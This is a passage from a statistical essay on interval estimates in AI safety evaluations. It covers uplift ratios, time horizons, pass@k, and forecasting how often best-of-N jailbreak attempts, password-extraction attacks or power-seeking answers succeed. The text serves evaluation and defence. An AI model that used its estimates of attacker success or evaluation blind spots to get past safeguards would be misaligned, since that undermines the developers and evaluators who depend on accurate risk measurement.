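Other uplift studies report quantities that look like ratios of success rates but aren't. The figure of 4.16 that Zhang gives for novices on biology questions, for example, is an odds ratio. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio OR corresponds to a ratio of rates equal to

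OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR).

If the success rate without AI is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a ratio of rates of 3.6. The study's own adjusted rates, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give about 3.4. Treating the 5% as exact gives a confidence interval of 2.4 to 5.3 for the ratio of rates. The odds ratio and the ratio of rates differ more at higher base rates. When half of novices succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 means that AI multiplies the success rate by only 1.6. Odds ratios also have no upper limit, so the ceiling on finite intervals applies to them too.

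A single figure also hides large differences between benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, average scores were 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, a ratio of 5.4. On a long virology task for which all participants received the key research paper, the scores were 53.4% and 58.2%, a ratio of 0.9. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. Their answers are not the independent trials that the binomial model assumes, and treating them as independent would give an interval that is too narrow.

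Some developers use ratios of average scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.7. The denominator is far from zero, so a finite interval can have good coverage. But a score that gives partial credit for a plan is not the chance that the plan succeeds, so the ratio of scores may differ greatly from the ratio of success rates.

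### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is a ratio in disguise. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues fit a logistic curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take human experts. If t is the length of a task in hours, the curve is

log-odds of success = a − b log₂ t.

The coefficient a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, and b is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours is a/b.

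Kwa and colleagues compute an interval for the horizon by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resample the families of related tasks, then the tasks within each family and then the attempts at each task, refitting the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Each repetition selects tasks anew, which is sensible for a claim about tasks in general. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about four times the estimate, while the estimate is less than three times the lower end.

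This asymmetry grows quickly when the slope is uncertain. Suppose a is 2 with a standard error of 0.8, the slope b is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.25, and the errors are uncorrelated. The estimated horizon is 10 hours. The slope is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call statistically significant, but Fieller's 95% interval for the horizon runs from 1.6 hours to 76 years. If the standard error of the slope were 0.32, the slope would be less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the interval would have no upper limit.

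The slope is hardest to estimate for the strongest models. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, including the longest, the estimate of how fast success falls with length depends on a few failures, and the horizon is longer than any task tested. A bootstrap will usually still return a finite interval, because every refitted curve with a positive slope crosses 50% somewhere. But some refitted slopes may be close to zero, giving extremely long horizons, or negative, meaning that the model does better on longer tasks. The upper end of the interval then depends heavily on how many such curves the resampling produces and how the analyst treats them. By Gleser and Hwang's result, an interval that is always finite can't have guaranteed coverage here either. When the slope is this uncertain, a lower bound on the horizon is the more defensible figure to publish.

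## Rare failures at scale and the largest of several rates

If every use of a model has the same failure rate, an interval for that rate converts directly into one for the chance of at least one failure over many uses. But real prompts have different failure rates, so an evaluation can leave the effect of repeated attempts undetermined, however many prompts it includes, and the interval then depends on the prior. When evaluators try several set-ups and want the highest success rate among them, the interval for that rate is usually too high under flat priors, and with ten equally good set-ups it almost never contains the true value.

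### Two populations that one run per prompt can't separate

Suppose that in population A every prompt makes the model fail 1% of the time. In population B, 1% of prompts always make it fail and the rest never do. An evaluator draws prompts at random and runs each one once. In both populations each run fails with probability 1%, independently of the others, so any given set of results is as likely under A as under B. But after 100 tries per prompt, 63% of the prompts in A will have produced at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% in B.

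The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can retry the same request, or if an agent meets the same situation every day. If each user instead sends one new random prompt, the chance of at least one failure depends only on the average rate, so the difference doesn't matter.

Bayes' rule shows what happens to the posterior. For any data x,

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)] = P(A) / P(B),

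because the two likelihoods are equal. An evaluator who starts with even odds still has even odds after a million prompts.

In practice the prior is rarely so explicit. An evaluator who fits one shared failure rate implicitly gives population B a prior probability of zero. With a uniform prior on that rate, 10 failures in 1,000 prompts give a 95% interval of 42% to 84% for the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries at a prompt. With 1,000 failures in 100,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 61% to 66%. If the prompts come from population B, the true value is 1%, so both intervals miss it and the extra data do not correct the error.

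### What repeated runs reveal

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give the general rule. With m runs per prompt, the probability of seeing c failures on a random prompt is the binomial probability averaged over all prompts. The binomial probability is a polynomial of degree m in the prompt's failure rate p, so its average depends only on the first m moments of the distribution of rates (the averages of p, p², ..., pᵐ). The share of prompts with no failure in k tries is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which depends on the first k moments. The data therefore determine this share when k is at most m, but generally not when k is larger, even with unlimited prompts.

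Most distributions produce no pattern that identifies them, but there are exceptions. In population B, two runs of the same prompt always agree, and with enough prompts this shows that every rate is either 0 or 1.

The next table shows five populations, each with an average failure rate of 1%. In three of them, the failure rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution.

| Distribution of failure rates | Prompts that fail in both of two runs | Prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries |
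|---|---|---|
| All 1% (population A) | 0.01% | 63% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.02% | 50% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.1% | 22% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% always fail (population B) | 1% | 1% |

One run per prompt can't distinguish these rows from one another. Two runs per prompt can, given enough prompts, but some other populations would give the same two-run results as the third row. In one, 10% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The average rate is again 1%, and 0.1% of prompts again fail both runs, but only 10% fail at least once in 100 tries. In another, about 0.09% of prompts always fail and the others fail 0.91% of the time. Two runs give the same results, but 60% of prompts fail at least once in 100 tries.

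These two cases are the extremes, so with two runs per prompt and unlimited prompts, the evaluator would know only that the answer lies between 10% and 60%. Someone who assumes a Beta distribution will still report an interval that narrows around 22% as prompts are added. If the true value is anything else in the range, coverage falls to zero. A more flexible prior can keep the interval wide, but the prior alone still determines how the posterior spreads over the range, so a true value near either end may stay outside the interval however many prompts the evaluator adds. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not guarantee coverage here, because it requires data that are informative about every unknown.

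### Beta models of success in k attempts

Researchers who forecast the results of repeated attempts usually accept a Beta assumption, because it turns a few runs per task into a complete curve. The same algebra applies whether the outcome is a failure or a dangerous success. If success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across tasks, the share of tasks with no success in k attempts is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

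For large k, this falls in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means that many tasks have rates close to zero, so it falls slowly with extra attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this law to predict how often attackers will get a harmful answer. They fit α and β by maximum likelihood, then extrapolate from the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer. For example, if that share is 40% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, they predict that it will be 40% × (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 20%, after 1,000. When they use 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, their average error is less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for their baseline.

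The obvious alternative, calculating 1 − (1 − rate)ᵏ from each task's observed success rate, tends to give too low a figure because it treats a task with no successes in five attempts as impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms this bias in simulations and instead uses an unbiased estimate, the proportion of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that include a success. But that estimate needs at least k attempts per task.

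Accurate forecasts don't imply accurate intervals. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, do check intervals. They allow a mixture of up to four Beta distributions and calculate 95% intervals from the curvature of the likelihood near its peak. These are confidence intervals based on a large-sample approximation, but they depend on the shape of the mixture just as a Bayesian interval would. For 20 models on 30 competition mathematics problems, the researchers used five attempts per problem to estimate three quantities:

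- the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts
- the chance of 60 successes in 60 attempts
- the first quantity averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60

All 60 intervals contained the value calculated from 80 recorded attempts per problem.

This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would give, because each model contributes three intervals from one fit and all the models attempted the same problems. The intervals also allow for variation in which 30 problems were drawn, while the reference value uses the same 30, so they should contain it more than 95% of the time. Their average widths are 25 to 30 percentage points.

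Singh and Singh test the Beta assumption more severely, using public records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculate what an evaluator would learn from 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of problems with the same mix of difficulty. For Meta's Llama 3 70B on a set of mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The recorded attempts put it at 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrinks to between 3.08% and 3.19%, so the ambiguity can nearly disappear with far fewer than 1,000 attempts per problem.

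A fitted Beta distribution can be wrong even when the data are good enough to determine the answer. On a set of school-level problems, the same model solves every problem but one in more than 20% of attempts, and solves the remaining one in 13 of 10,000 attempts. No Beta distribution has that shape. Singh and Singh fitted one to the results of 64 attempts per problem and forecast an unsolved share of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts. The full records give a 95% credible interval of 0.09% to 0.38%, so the forecast is at least 85 times too low. In their three other cases, the forecast unsolved share exceeds the interval's upper end by 4.5% to 29%. If solving a problem were dangerous, the forecast would overstate the danger in the first case and understate it in the other three.

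Another interval assumes nothing about how success rates are distributed across tasks. Let q be the share of tasks with no success in m attempts. For k greater than m, the share with no success in k attempts is at most q, because further attempts can only lower it, and at least q^(k/m), the value if all tasks had the same rate. Applying these bounds to a Clopper–Pearson interval for q gives an interval with guaranteed coverage. In 20,000 simulated evaluations based on the Llama mathematics results, with 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, every interval contained the true share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which was 3.1%. But the typical interval ran from practically zero to 27.5%. It is this wide because it drops the Beta assumption and uses only the number of unsolved problems.

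### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Running each prompt more times doesn't show how the model responds to prompts the evaluator has never tried. A model may answer billions of requests, but an evaluation of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a kind of request that occurs once in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst unseen request will be. For each evaluation request they measure the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, either by repeated sampling or directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular output. They convert it to a score,

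ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests above a score is nearly linear in that score, once the score is high enough. They therefore fit a straight line,

log(share of requests above ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it. The forecast for the worst of n requests is the score that one request in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a.

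Suppose the line passes through a probability of 0.1% for the riskiest request in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Between these points, −log p falls by a third. If the line continues, −log p falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 requests, 13% for 100,000 and 26% for a million.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, extrapolating from 100 to 1,000 requests to between 10,000 and 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Forecasts of how often a model would choose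 a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions were closer, with an average error of five percentage points.

These are errors of point forecasts. Jones and colleagues list "add uncertainty estimates to our forecasts" as a possible improvement, so they give no interval whose coverage we could check. Ordinary regression errors wouldn't supply a reliable one, because the ten scores are sorted and therefore not independent, and the line may not continue beyond them.

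The shape of the tail matters more as the extrapolation gets longer. In the standard model for scores above a high threshold, a shape parameter ξ is positive for a tail heavier than exponential, negative for a bounded tail, and zero for an exponential tail, which gives the straight line. If the scale of the tail is one unit, making the target a hundred times rarer raises the forecast score by 4.6 units when ξ is 0, by 9.9 when it is 0.3, and by 2.5 when it is −0.3. An estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, by the usual large-sample formula. The straight-line method leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes ξ is zero.

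Small samples can give misleading estimates of ξ. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, reported in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ for the toxicity of its answers by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Every condition in the pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so an acceptable fit is no evidence that the estimated shape is right.

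A formula for the chance of exceeding a threshold can also give a forecast that is far too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) writes the chance that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ. The paper splits 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If no evaluation query in such a split exceeded τ, the estimated F(τ) would be 1, so the forecast would be zero for any n. If the queries are treated as independent, the rule of three would still allow 0.13% of them to exceed τ, and the chance that at least one deployment query does so could then be 99.9%.

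Methods with a coverage guarantee reach the same limit. Conformal prediction, which sets a bound from the ranks of past scores, guarantees coverage without assuming a particular distribution. But a new score exceeds the highest of 1,000 past scores with probability about 1 in 1,001. As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, classical conformal methods can't guarantee a bound that is exceeded less often, because that requires extrapolating beyond those scores. Methods that fit an extreme-value tail can set such a bound, but their coverage is asymptotic and depends on assumptions about the tail.

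### Training a model so that the forecast works

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts:

- Random noise in the highest evaluation scores, which makes the forecast too high on average when the line uses ten scores.
- Curvature of the tail, which can push the forecast either way.
- Rare kinds of input that occur in deployment but not in the evaluation, which make it too low.

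Only the noise has a known distribution, which is the same for every model apart from its scale. An interval built from that distribution would have its stated coverage only if the other two parts were negligible, and they often aren't. For real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested.

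Their remedy is to change the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set, use the first to forecast the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. The model could become predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method blocks adjustments that would raise an input's risk score.

In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

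A straight tail is more plausible in a model trained to have one, but evaluators then need to check that deployment resembles the training inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum score their method by the squared error of a single forecast, which doesn't show how often an interval around that forecast would contain the true value.

### The best of several set-ups

An evaluator may test a model with ten different prompts or sets of tools and ask how well it does with the best one, since a capable attacker would find that one. The quantity to estimate is then the largest of the ten success rates.

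The maximum has a kink wherever the two highest rates are equal. If p₁ is slightly above p₂, the maximum equals p₁, and small changes in p₂ don't affect it. If p₂ is slightly above p₁, the reverse is true. No single linear function approximates the maximum on both sides of a tie, so the large-sample theorem for nearly linear functionals doesn't apply there.

Kitagawa, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior distribution of nondifferentiable functions*, study functions that may have kinks but no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. They assume that, in large samples, the posterior of the underlying parameters agrees with both the sampling distribution of the estimate and its bootstrap approximation. The posterior of the function then also agrees with the bootstrap, but statisticians already knew that the bootstrap can fail at kinks. Kitagawa and colleagues therefore conclude that one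 can't presume credible intervals for such a function to be valid confidence intervals, even when the intervals for the parameters are.

Ten set-ups with the same true success rate p show how large the failure can be. Suppose there are enough trials for a normal approximation, and let s be the standard error of each observed rate. The observed rate for set-up i is then p + s zᵢ, where zᵢ is standard normal noise. With flat priors, a posterior draw adds a second, independent error of the same size:

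draw for set-up i = p + s (zᵢ + wᵢ).

Over repeated evaluations, the sum zᵢ + wᵢ has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten independent standard normal values averages 1.54, so the posterior mean of the maximum averages √2 × 1.54 = 2.18 standard errors above the true value. This is a larger overstatement than that of the highest observed rate, which averages 1.54 standard errors too high.

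In this approximation, each set-up's posterior probability of having a rate of at most p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 across evaluations. The posterior probability that the maximum is at most p is the product of the ten set-ups' probabilities. The 95% interval lies wholly above the true value whenever that product is below 2.5%, which happens in 99.5% of evaluations.

| Equally good set-ups | Average excess of the posterior mean, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
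|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.5% |

With 100 trials of each of ten set-ups, all with a true rate of 20%, the standard error of each estimated rate is 4 percentage points and the posterior mean of the maximum averages about 29%. With 10,000 trials of each, that mean averages about 20.9%. This overstatement is small enough to ignore for most decisions, but coverage is still 0.5% because the interval has narrowed in proportion to the overstatement.

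Coverage is worst when the rates are exactly tied. If one set-up's rate is higher than the other nine by at least four standard errors, the maximum behaves almost like a single rate and coverage is close to 95%. More trials help when there is a gap, because they shrink the standard error relative to it. But near-ties are plausible when the set-ups are small variations on one another, and a flat prior on all ten rates gives such clustering a very low probability.

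The error overstates the danger, but it is an unreliable safety margin because it grows with the number of set-ups and shrinks with the number of trials. A developer who tests an old model with two set-ups and a new one with ten could report an increase in capability where there is none. The interval also accounts only for the set-ups the evaluator tried, and an attacker may find one that works better.

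For a strong model, the interval for a long chain of stages with independent uniform priors errs in the opposite direction and is too low, as in the ten-stage example. Martin's result about convex regions explains part of that understatement, and it also explains the overstatement for the largest of several rates. The sets of rates whose maximum is at most a given value form a convex region with a sharp corner where the rates are tied, and the posterior puts too much probability outside that region, where the maximum is higher. An evaluator who picks the best of several set-ups at every stage and then multiplies the results will make both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

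## Models that pool tasks or prompts

Independent flat priors treat each success rate as unrelated to the others, which is why they do so badly when ten set-ups are equally good. A hierarchical model estimates how success rates vary from task to task and uses that distribution as the prior for each task. If the model is right, its intervals are narrower than intervals computed separately for each task, and their coverage averaged over the tasks is close to 95%. But coverage is above 95% for tasks with typical success rates and falls below it when the rate is exceptional. When a task's true success rate is exceptionally high, the intervals that miss it usually lie below it.

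### From single trials to a population of tasks

A hierarchical model has at least three levels. At the bottom level, each trial of a task succeeds independently with that task's rate p, as before. At the next level, the rates of different tasks come from a common distribution with a centre and a spread. At the top level, the analyst puts priors on the centre and spread and estimates both from all the tasks at once. Further levels can group tasks into domains, such as coding or chemistry.

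Suppose the rates in a suite follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%, and a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at one task. The posterior for that task is Beta(7, 13). Its mean is 35%, halfway between the observed 60% and the suite's 10%, because the Beta(1, 9) distribution counts as much as ten attempts. The 95% interval runs from 16% to 57%, whereas a uniform prior for the task alone would give 31% to 83%.

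This pull towards the group is called partial pooling, and it can correct some of the failures of independent priors. For example, if ten set-ups are equally good, a pooled model can estimate that their rates hardly differ, and so overstate the highest rate much less.

### Coverage on average and for one task

The arithmetic is simplest with normal errors, a normal distribution of true values across tasks, and a known mean and spread. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and s the standard error of one task's own estimate. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, give a standard formula that amounts to

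pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group mean, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 × s√w on either side of the estimate. If s equals τ, then w is one half and the interval is 29% narrower than one based on the task alone. Doubling the number of trials on the task would narrow the task-only interval by the same amount.

The cost is bias. If a task's true value lies d between-task deviations above the group mean, the pooled estimate is too low by (1 − w)dτ on average. The interval contains the true value when

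|z − d × s/τ| < 1.96 × √(1 + s²/τ²),

where z is a standard normal error. With s equal to τ, the right-hand side is 2.77, which gives these results:

| Distance above the group mean, in between-task deviations | Share of tasks at least this far above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 16% | 96% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 11% |

Average coverage over the population of tasks is exactly 95%. For a task two or more standard deviations above the mean, an interval that misses the true value almost always lies entirely below it. More trials help because the estimate then relies less on the group. With four times as many trials, coverage at three standard deviations rises from 41% to 76%. With a quarter as many, it falls to 5%, so the problem is worst in small evaluations, where pooling is most attractive.

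The task on which a model does unusually well may be the dangerous one, because a model that fails at most attack methods can still do harm through the one it has mastered. Suppose the model's true success rate on one task in the Beta(1, 9) suite is 60%. The pooled interval from ten trials contains 60% in only 38% of evaluations and lies below it in the rest. A uniform prior for that task alone gives 98% coverage.

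Averages can hide such tasks even without pooling. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a Qwen model's success rates on 104 banking-support tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The average rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks.

There is a good Bayesian reply to this criticism. Most tasks with an exceptional observed result owe part of it to luck, so pooling is a sensible way to screen a large suite if the population distribution is right. But the reply assumes that the evaluator knows nothing to set the task apart from the rest. If a developer has trained the model on that particular skill, the task is no longer a random draw from the group, and the evaluator should also report an interval from its own trials. (Yu and Hoff construct intervals that borrow from the group but keep the same coverage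 for every task.)

### HiBayES and its small-data claims

AISI has built a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, begin with a single model tested in two domains. If the model answers kⱼ of nⱼ questions correctly in domain j, then

kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1).

Here μ is the average log-odds across domains, with a broad prior centred on a 50% success rate. The prior for the spread σ, in the last line, is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.

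Luettgau and colleagues write that models of this type give stable and valid estimates with fewer than 20 data points. *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's web summary of their paper, also presents the framework as a way to evaluate reliably with less data. Neither the paper nor the summary reports a test of coverage.

The two-domain example doesn't test the small-data claim either, because it uses 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary confidence intervals would be almost identical to these. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the standard errors of the raw averages look much narrower than their intervals, but a bar of one standard error on each side is about half as wide as a 95% interval.

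With little data, the prior on σ would matter a lot. If each domain had only 20 questions and the model answered 9 correctly in one and 17 in the other, the prior would pull both estimates to around 65%, within about three percentage points of each other. The interval for reasoning would end at about 78%, below the 84% from the full data. The estimates would be stable because the prior assumes that domains hardly differ.

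Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for a related model, in which the rates for clusters of questions follow a Beta distribution around an overall rate. At overall rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, the credible interval for the overall rate had close to nominal coverage, while methods that ignored the clusters generally had below-nominal coverage in small samples. However, they drew the spread across clusters in each simulated dataset from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior. They also tested coverage only for the overall rate, so their results provide no evidence about coverage for a cluster with an unusual rate.

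### The benchmark or the wider population of questions

Coverage also depends on which average the evaluator wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish two targets:

- Benchmark accuracy is the model's average success rate on the questions in the benchmark.
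- Generalized accuracy is its average success rate on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark.

Suppose there are M questions with N attempts at each. Let v be the average of p(1 − p) over the questions and T the variance of p from one question to another. The sampling variance of the observed average is then

for benchmark accuracy: v/(MN)

for generalized accuracy: v/(MN) + T/M.

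More attempts per question reduce the first term, but only more questions can reduce T/M. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the second formula and applies it to 20 simulated tasks, with true success rates drawn from a uniform distribution and 20 attempts at each task. The correct standard error for the wider population is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.93.

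In repeated simulations of this kind, an interval based on the smaller figure would contain the average for the 20 tasks about 98% of the time, but the population average only about 53%. With 100 attempts per task, coverage of the population average would fall to about 26%, because more attempts narrow the interval but don't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks.

The opposite mistake, also common, is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Differences between questions add to the standard deviation, but they cause no sampling error if the questions are fixed.

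Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which have the same basic structure as HiBayES. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success are the sum of the AI model's ability and a normally distributed question effect. They use simulations and results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that this approach can estimate generalized accuracy correctly with narrower intervals than methods without a regression model. NIST's summary adds that the statistical model must be well specified.

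Evaluators can also use mixed models to decide whether to add attempts or questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about logical validity. Success varied more between questions on the table problems, and more between attempts at the same question on the logic problems. On the table problems, an evaluator who wants to estimate generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from extra questions than from extra attempts.

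For dangerous capabilities, the wider population of tasks is often unclear. The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that tasks are selected at random, but experts usually choose tasks that are alarming or practical to test. Running more attempts at each task does not correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### What a few tasks can't reveal

The number of tasks, far more than the number of trials, limits how well an evaluator can estimate the spread between tasks. A simple estimate of the between-task variance, τ², subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance of the task results. When the true τ² equals the sampling variance, this estimate is zero or negative 39% of the time with three tasks, 26% with five and 11% with eleven. An evaluator who then sets the spread to zero will give every task the same estimated rate.

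A Bayesian prior on the spread prevents this, but it strongly affects the answer when there are few tasks. With two tasks and flat priors on the mean and the spread, the posterior isn't a proper distribution. The Active Site trial's model uses only five tasks to estimate how much the effect of AI varies.

The two HiBayES domains show how a narrow prior behaves. Their log-odds differ by about 1.8, which would be extraordinary if σ were near 0.1. The fitted σ is only about 0.35 because, despite more than 8,000 questions, there are just two domains to estimate it from. Luettgau and colleagues don't predict the tested model's score in a third domain, but their statistical model implies a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 83%, almost exactly the range between the first two scores. If all three domains are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the third has only a one-in-three chance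 of falling between the other two, whatever that distribution is, so the rest of the 95% comes from the prior.

Any prediction about a new task depends on the spread in this way. Suppose the median task has log-odds of −4, a success rate of 1.8%:

| Standard deviation of log-odds between tasks | Average success rate over tasks | Share of tasks with a rate above 10% | Rate that 2.5% of tasks exceed |
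|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 18% | 48% |

The conversion from log-odds to rates is curved, so a larger spread raises the average rate even when the median stays the same. The share of tasks with success rates above 10% changes by a factor of nearly a thousand. If results from a handful of tasks can't distinguish a spread of 0.5 from a spread of 2, the prior determines whether the evaluator reports a negligible danger or a serious one. A HalfNormal(0.1) prior puts the probability of a spread above 0.5 at less than one in a million.

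Older evaluations can supply a prior when the new one has few trials. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict how a model will do on a new benchmark from at most 31 of its results. They compute a prior mean m from public results and give it the weight of two trials, so after k successes in n trials the estimate is

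(2m + k)/(2 + n).

After 31 trials, changing the prior mean m from 10% to 90% moves the estimate by less than five percentage points. On the public test set, giving the prior the weight of 32 trials made the predictions clearly worse, and using public results to set m did no better overall than setting it to 50%.

These are tests of point predictions, and Ergun and colleagues say they did not evaluate interval coverage. They caution that "a narrow posterior interval is not a validated guarantee" of real-world coverage, because their model doesn't fully represent differences between questions, dependence between outcomes or uncertainty about m.

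When no trials succeed, this prior has the same fault as the Jeffreys prior, but more severely. If m is 5% and all 20 trials fail, the 95% upper bound is about 2.7%. If the true rate is 3%, about 54% of 20-trial evaluations will have no successes and report a bound that is too low.

### When the model is wrong

All the coverage figures for pooled intervals so far assume that the statistical model is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe what happens in large samples when it isn't. The posterior settles on the parameter value whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of true to predicted probabilities. For a single parameter, the variances are

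posterior: 1/(nV)

estimate in repeated samples: J/(nV²),

where V measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at that value and J is the variance of its slope from one observation to another. In a correct model V equals J, so the two variances agree.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the analyst assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% interval for the mean has 49% coverage, however large the sample. The posterior is centered correctly but is only a third as wide as it should be. Coverage approaches zero as the real standard deviation grows.

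Dependent trials also make intervals too narrow. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attempts in one batch, and shared conditions such as a slow server give any two outcomes a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the observed rate is then 2.9 times the binomial value, and coverage falls to about 75%. With 100 attempts in the batch, it falls to about 45%. A model with a level for batches can account for this correlation, but only if there are several batches.

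The distribution chosen for rates across tasks may also have the wrong shape. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task, Luettgau and colleagues found that models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks. A beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in the success probability, fitted the results better than a binomial one, but a better fit doesn't show that the model's intervals have their stated coverage.

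Suppose nine tasks in ten share a low true value and the tenth has a much higher one. The high tasks then lie exactly three between-task standard deviations above the mean. In a normal population, only about one task in 740 would be that far above it. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, and s equals τ, coverage is 41% for the high tasks and 99% for the rest. Average coverage is still 93%, which looks acceptable. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) warn in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that intervals that assume normally distributed group means may have coverage well below the stated level when the assumption fails.

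Assuming a distribution of the wrong shape affects quantities at the top of the hierarchy less, but it can still affect them. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, study models from physics in which the analyst replaces a complicated distribution of the data with a normal one. If the mean and covariance are correct, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter, but it can still be too narrow or too wide.

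Errors by automated graders are worse, because they move the posterior to the wrong value. Suppose a grader passes 3% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. If the true success rate is 2%, the grader will report success in

0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%

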